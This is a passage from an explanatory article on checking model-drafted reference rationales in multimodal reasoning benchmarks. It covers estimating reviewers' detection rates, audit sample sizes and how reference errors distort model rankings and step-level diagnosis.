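Real reviewers also change steps that were already right. Rewording a correct step raises the correction rate without removing an error, and changing an accurate reading to a wrong one introduces an error. VRC-Bench's verifiers edited for clarity as well as correctness, so the 25% probably includes rewordings as well as corrections of errors.

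### Measuring the detection rate

The builders can estimate *c* by planting known errors in some drafts, mixing these with the rest, and counting how many of the errors reviewers repair. If reviewers repair 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. At a correction rate of 25%, that range would mean that between 3% and 12% of the references are still flawed.

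The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. *ViRectify* (Hei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can correct mistaken reasoning about videos, so it needed many faulty solutions. GPT-4o produced 7,788 of them by inserting errors into correct solutions, and eight small models produced another 26,130 by getting questions wrong on their own. GPT-4o's instructions were to insert a subtle error that affects at least two later steps and leads to a wrong final answer.

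That method would make a poor test of reviewers, because anyone who compares the last line with the answer key can tell that something is wrong. A better planted error leaves the answer correct, such as placing the gate on the wrong side of the garden. Real errors are better still, and experts could find them by checking 100 drafts with no time limit. The uncorrected drafts would then go into the ordinary reviewers' queue.

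The other way to estimate *c* is to have two people review the same drafts separately and compare what they find. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 flaws, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, which suggests that B catches about 60% of flaws. If B's 24 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 40:

Estimated total = A's flaws × B's flaws ÷ flaws found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

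Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw that A found than one that A missed. This assumption fails when both read the same draft, because anchoring pulls them towards the same mistakes. Suppose the drafts also contain 20 misreadings so plausible that neither reviewer questions them. The lists don't change, so the formula still gives 40, but the true total is 60 and 24 flaws remain instead of 4. Estimates from a shared draft are therefore usually too low. The estimate improves if one reviewer writes down what the image shows before opening the draft.

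This calculation is possible for the CRYSTAL items that two annotators checked separately, but not for OMIBench, because its second reviewer sees each item only after the first has edited it.

### What an audit can show

In an audit, someone re-examines a random sample of the finished references. Small samples are unreliable. Under MM-THEBench's rule, Huang and colleagues accept a reviewer's work if less than 10% of the sample fails, which for a sample of 20 means no more than one bad item. If 15% of the reviewer's items are really defective, the chance of seeing fewer than two in the sample is:

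0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.18

So a reviewer with 200 questions and a 15% defect rate would pass about one time in six, leaving about 27 defective items among the 180 that nobody re-examined. The rule is also harsh on good reviewers. One with a 5% defect rate would fail 26% of the time and have to revise everything.

Checking more items gives a much tighter limit on the defect rate. If an auditor checks 300 items and finds no defects, the true rate is probably no higher than about 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would have no defects only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the auditor checks only 30 items and finds no defects, the limit is about 10%. When a sample has no defects, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives the approximate limit.

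This limit covers only defects that the auditor can recognise. If the auditor notices half of them, finding none in 300 items shows only that the defect rate is probably below 2%. The auditor therefore needs to be a more careful reader than the original reviewer, or at least someone who hasn't seen the draft.

An audit report also has to say whether it counts steps or whole rationales. If each step has an error rate *e* and errors are independent, the share of rationales with at least one false step is:

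1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps

If errors were independent, an error rate of 2% per step would put at least one error in about 8% of rationales with 4.17 steps, the average in MM-THEBench, and in 21% of those with 11.6 steps, the average in CRYSTAL. Keeping 95% of CRYSTAL's rationales free of errors would require a step error rate below about 0.4%. In practice errors cluster, since one misreading often leads to another, so somewhat fewer rationales would contain errors.

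### Review in nine benchmarks

Three more benchmarks started from model drafts, and their review ranges from three full rounds to a partial check.

Qi and colleagues describe VCR-Bench as manually annotated in the abstract, but according to the method section, Gemini 2.0 generated the rationales and people then verified them. The paper doesn't report how many people did this or how long it took, and time matters a great deal with video. One question is about where an umbrella ends up after a shopkeeper's fight with a masked intruder. The first three steps of the reference rationale cover ten seconds, in which the intruder grabs the umbrella and throws it into a door, where it sticks. The last step is that the umbrella doesn't appear again. A reviewer can check the first three steps in a minute, but has to watch the rest of the video to confirm the last.

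Qi and colleagues suspect that their annotators wrote more sophisticated annotations for short clips because these are easier to understand. If so, less thought went into the references for long videos. There is little sign, however, that the drafting gave Google's models an advantage. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 4.8 points on final answers but by only 1.3 on step recall.

*MME-CoF-Pro*, by Yu Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), tests models that generate videos. (VCR-Bench is from a different group, Yukun Qi's.) Each model receives an image and an instruction, such as to trace a path through a maze, and a judge model checks whether each reference step happens in the resulting clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the steps for all 303 items, and ten people corrected them in three rounds. The annotators checked that every step was necessary and that a viewer could verify it in a video, and they discussed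 disagreements until they agreed.

The main text describes these annotators as domain experts, but according to the appendix, they either have expertise in computer science or are undergraduates in related fields. That background is adequate for mazes and screenshots, but the benchmark also has items on CT scans, X-rays and chemistry.

ViRectify has by far the lightest human review for its size. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a correction for each of more than 30,000 faulty solutions. Each correction labels every step right or wrong, traces how errors spread, and explains the right answer by citing moments in the video. o4-mini worked from captions written by another model, so a mistake in a caption could pass into the correction. Three student annotators checked the faulty solutions, but only an unspecified subset of the corrections.

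One printed correction contradicts itself. The video shows an LED, a fluorescent bulb and a candle, and the faulty solution's conclusion is that all three turn electricity into light. According to the correction, lighting devices use chemical energy from wax, "not electrical energy", yet the stored answer is that electrical energy turns into light and heat. Hei and colleagues also report that over 98% of the correct solutions they started from were logically coherent, which is encouraging, although a coherent solution can still rest on a false caption.

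The table compares the review in these three benchmarks with the earlier six. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Benchmark | Who reviews | Share reviewed | Rounds | Time or cost | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VRC-Bench | A team of verifiers | All | One described | — | Over 25% corrected |
| MME-CoT | Annotators who also solve problems | All | One described | — | — |
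| OMIBench | Graduates and experts with competition training | All | Two, plus a senior expert for disputes | $5 per item | Kappa of nearly 0.86 |
| M3CoTBench | Medical students and specialists | All, but one specialist stage covers only flagged steps | Five stages, one by a model | — | — |
| MM-THEBench | Reviewers, then the research team | All, then a 10% sample | One, repeated if the sample fails | 5.4 minutes per question | Failures must stay below 10% in each reviewer's sample and below 30% in the final sample |
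| CRYSTAL | Trained annotators | All, a subset by two people | One, after a model's check | — | Under 5% sent back |
| VCR-Bench | People, not described | All | — | — | — |
| MME-CoF-Pro | Ten computer scientists and students | All | Three | — | — |
| ViRectify | Three students | A subset of the corrections | One described | — | — |

None of the nine gives a detection rate or a residual error rate. The figures in the last column measure other things, such as how often reviewers agreed or how many items they sent back.

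The number of rounds is also a poor guide to quality, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of being caught in each round, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The first round catches 55% of all errors. If each later round also caught 55% of the remaining errors, only 9% would be left after three rounds. Instead, 26% are left, and nearly all of them are hard ones. Another round helps most when it brings in someone with different knowledge, or someone who hasn't seen the draft.

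### References that people write

Corrected drafts don't have to be perfect to be useful. The fair comparison is with rationales that people write themselves.

For *VideoMathQA*, Rasheed, Shaker and colleagues (2025) had science graduates write all 2,945 steps for 420 questions about mathematics videos. This took about an hour per question, roughly eleven times as long as MM-THEBench's reviewers spent on a draft. Much of that difference comes from the material, which includes lectures and olympiad-style problems, so the comparison overstates what drafting saves. Chen and colleagues report a saving of 20% in one part of their OMIBench paper and 60% in another.

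Different people wrote the question and the steps. While working out the solutions, the annotators who wrote the steps changed about 30% of the questions to fix errors or improve clarity. They changed human work about as often as VRC-Bench's verifiers changed GPT-4o's, although the two figures cover different things. The 30% also doesn't measure errors in the steps, which came last and had no later stage to test them. The annotators could consult language models for clarification, so even this benchmark isn't entirely free of model influence.

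*MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon et al., 2025) provides a larger human-made set of 1,515 questions about videos. Native English speakers with graduate degrees wrote all the rationales, which average 92 words and four timestamps each. A senior reviewer made the final changes. At first another annotator also reviewed each item, but the team dropped this stage as the annotators became more proficient.

MINERVA has no published error rate, and its human references can go wrong in the same way as model drafts. One question is how long a woman would take to knead dough at twice her speed. In the reference, she starts mixing with a spoon at 1:11, starts kneading by hand at 1:21 and stops at 2:40, but the kneading time is given as 89 seconds, which includes the ten seconds with the spoon. Half of 89 is about 45 seconds, the correct option. Half of the hand-kneading time is about 40 seconds, and 45 is still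 the closest option, so checking the answer would not reveal the mistake.

Nagrani and colleagues also measured what a reference adds to automatic scoring. They had people and a judge model rate 400 pieces of model reasoning, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

| What the ratings cover | Correlation without a reference | With a reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the right moment in the video | 0.56 | 0.79 |
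| Perceiving it correctly | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Including every step | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning logically | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The reference helped most with facts about the video and not at all with logic, which is a good reason to spend most of the review time on visual grounding. But the result doesn't show that the references were correct, because the human raters also had them and didn't need to watch the videos. A wrong reference could have misled both the raters and the judge.

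The most thorough evidence about expert work comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions widely used to compare leading models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check each question, answer and rationale. They accepted 668 items unchanged and revised 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689, and published them with a note on what expertise each needs.

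Among the 1,832 items that did not pass unchanged, reviewers judged the rationale invalid more often than any other part. It was invalid in 65.9% of the mathematics items, 66.4% of the biology and medicine items, and 70.3% of the chemistry items. Answers were invalid far less often, in 36.8% of the mathematics items and 38.2% of the biology and medicine items. In one medical item, the original solution placed the cause of complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, in the wrong part of the brainstem.

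These shares exclude the 668 good items, so they don't apply to the whole exam. They may also overstate the problem for step scoring, because some faults were only in notation. What the other faults were is unclear, because the paper describes the most common fault in mathematics and biology rationales as missing information but elsewhere defines the same category as a conflict with established facts. Even so, expertise evidently doesn't guarantee a sound rationale, especially when only the answer is usually scored and nobody has much reason to check the steps.

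### How much review each use needs

The acceptable error rate for ranking models depends on how far apart their scores are. If 2% of the reference steps are false, a model that repeats those errors can gain up to two points of recall. On MME-CoT, GPT-4o's recall was 0.7 points higher than QVQ-72B's, so a few errors could reverse their order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 11-point lead over GPT-5 on MM-THEBench is too large for a 2% error rate to explain, although Gemini's role in choosing the steps could still account for much of it.

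Zhai and colleagues tested how errors affect a ranking, though for answers rather than steps. They scored seven models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. On the full set, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points. Despite the many errors corrected, the order stayed the same, except that two tied models separated. On the items with a revised question or answer, the order did change, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Some of these gains may be too large, because the experts could see repairs proposed by models when they settled the revisions.

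One full review by people who look at every image is probably enough for ranking models, if a careful audit of about 300 items follows and the comparison excludes the drafting model's family. Reviewing 1,000 questions would take 90 hours at MM-THEBench's pace, and the audit would add 100 hours at 20 minutes per item. Writing the same rationales at VideoMathQA's pace would take 1,000 hours.

Diagnosing single steps is more demanding. Someone who wants to know where a model went wrong will look at the steps that disagree with the reference, and some of those disagreements are the reference's fault. The better the model, the larger that share becomes. If 2% of the reference steps are false and errors are independent, the shares are:

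| Steps the model gets wrong | Disagreements in which the model is right |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 66% |

If a model errs on 1% of steps, two out of three of its apparent mistakes would be mistakes in the reference. References that were good enough to diagnose models from early 2025 may therefore be too unreliable for models from late 2026.

For this use, two people should check every step, and at least one should record what the image shows before reading the draft. When several strong models under test contradict the same reference step, someone should look at the image again. Zhai and colleagues similarly sent items back to experts when strong models consistently failed to reach the stored answer. They did not treat agreement between models as proof that an answer was right, which is sensible because models share many errors.

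In specialist fields, the reviewer's knowledge matters more than the number of readings. Computer scientists who review an item about a CT scan three times can remove vague or unnecessary steps, but they may still miss a misread lesion. Every item needs at least one reader who could have answered the question without the draft, and that person has to read the whole rationale, not only the steps a model has flagged. Some steps will still be in doubt, and Zhai and colleagues' "uncertain" label would suit them well, because a benchmark can leave an uncertain step out of the score without discarding the question.
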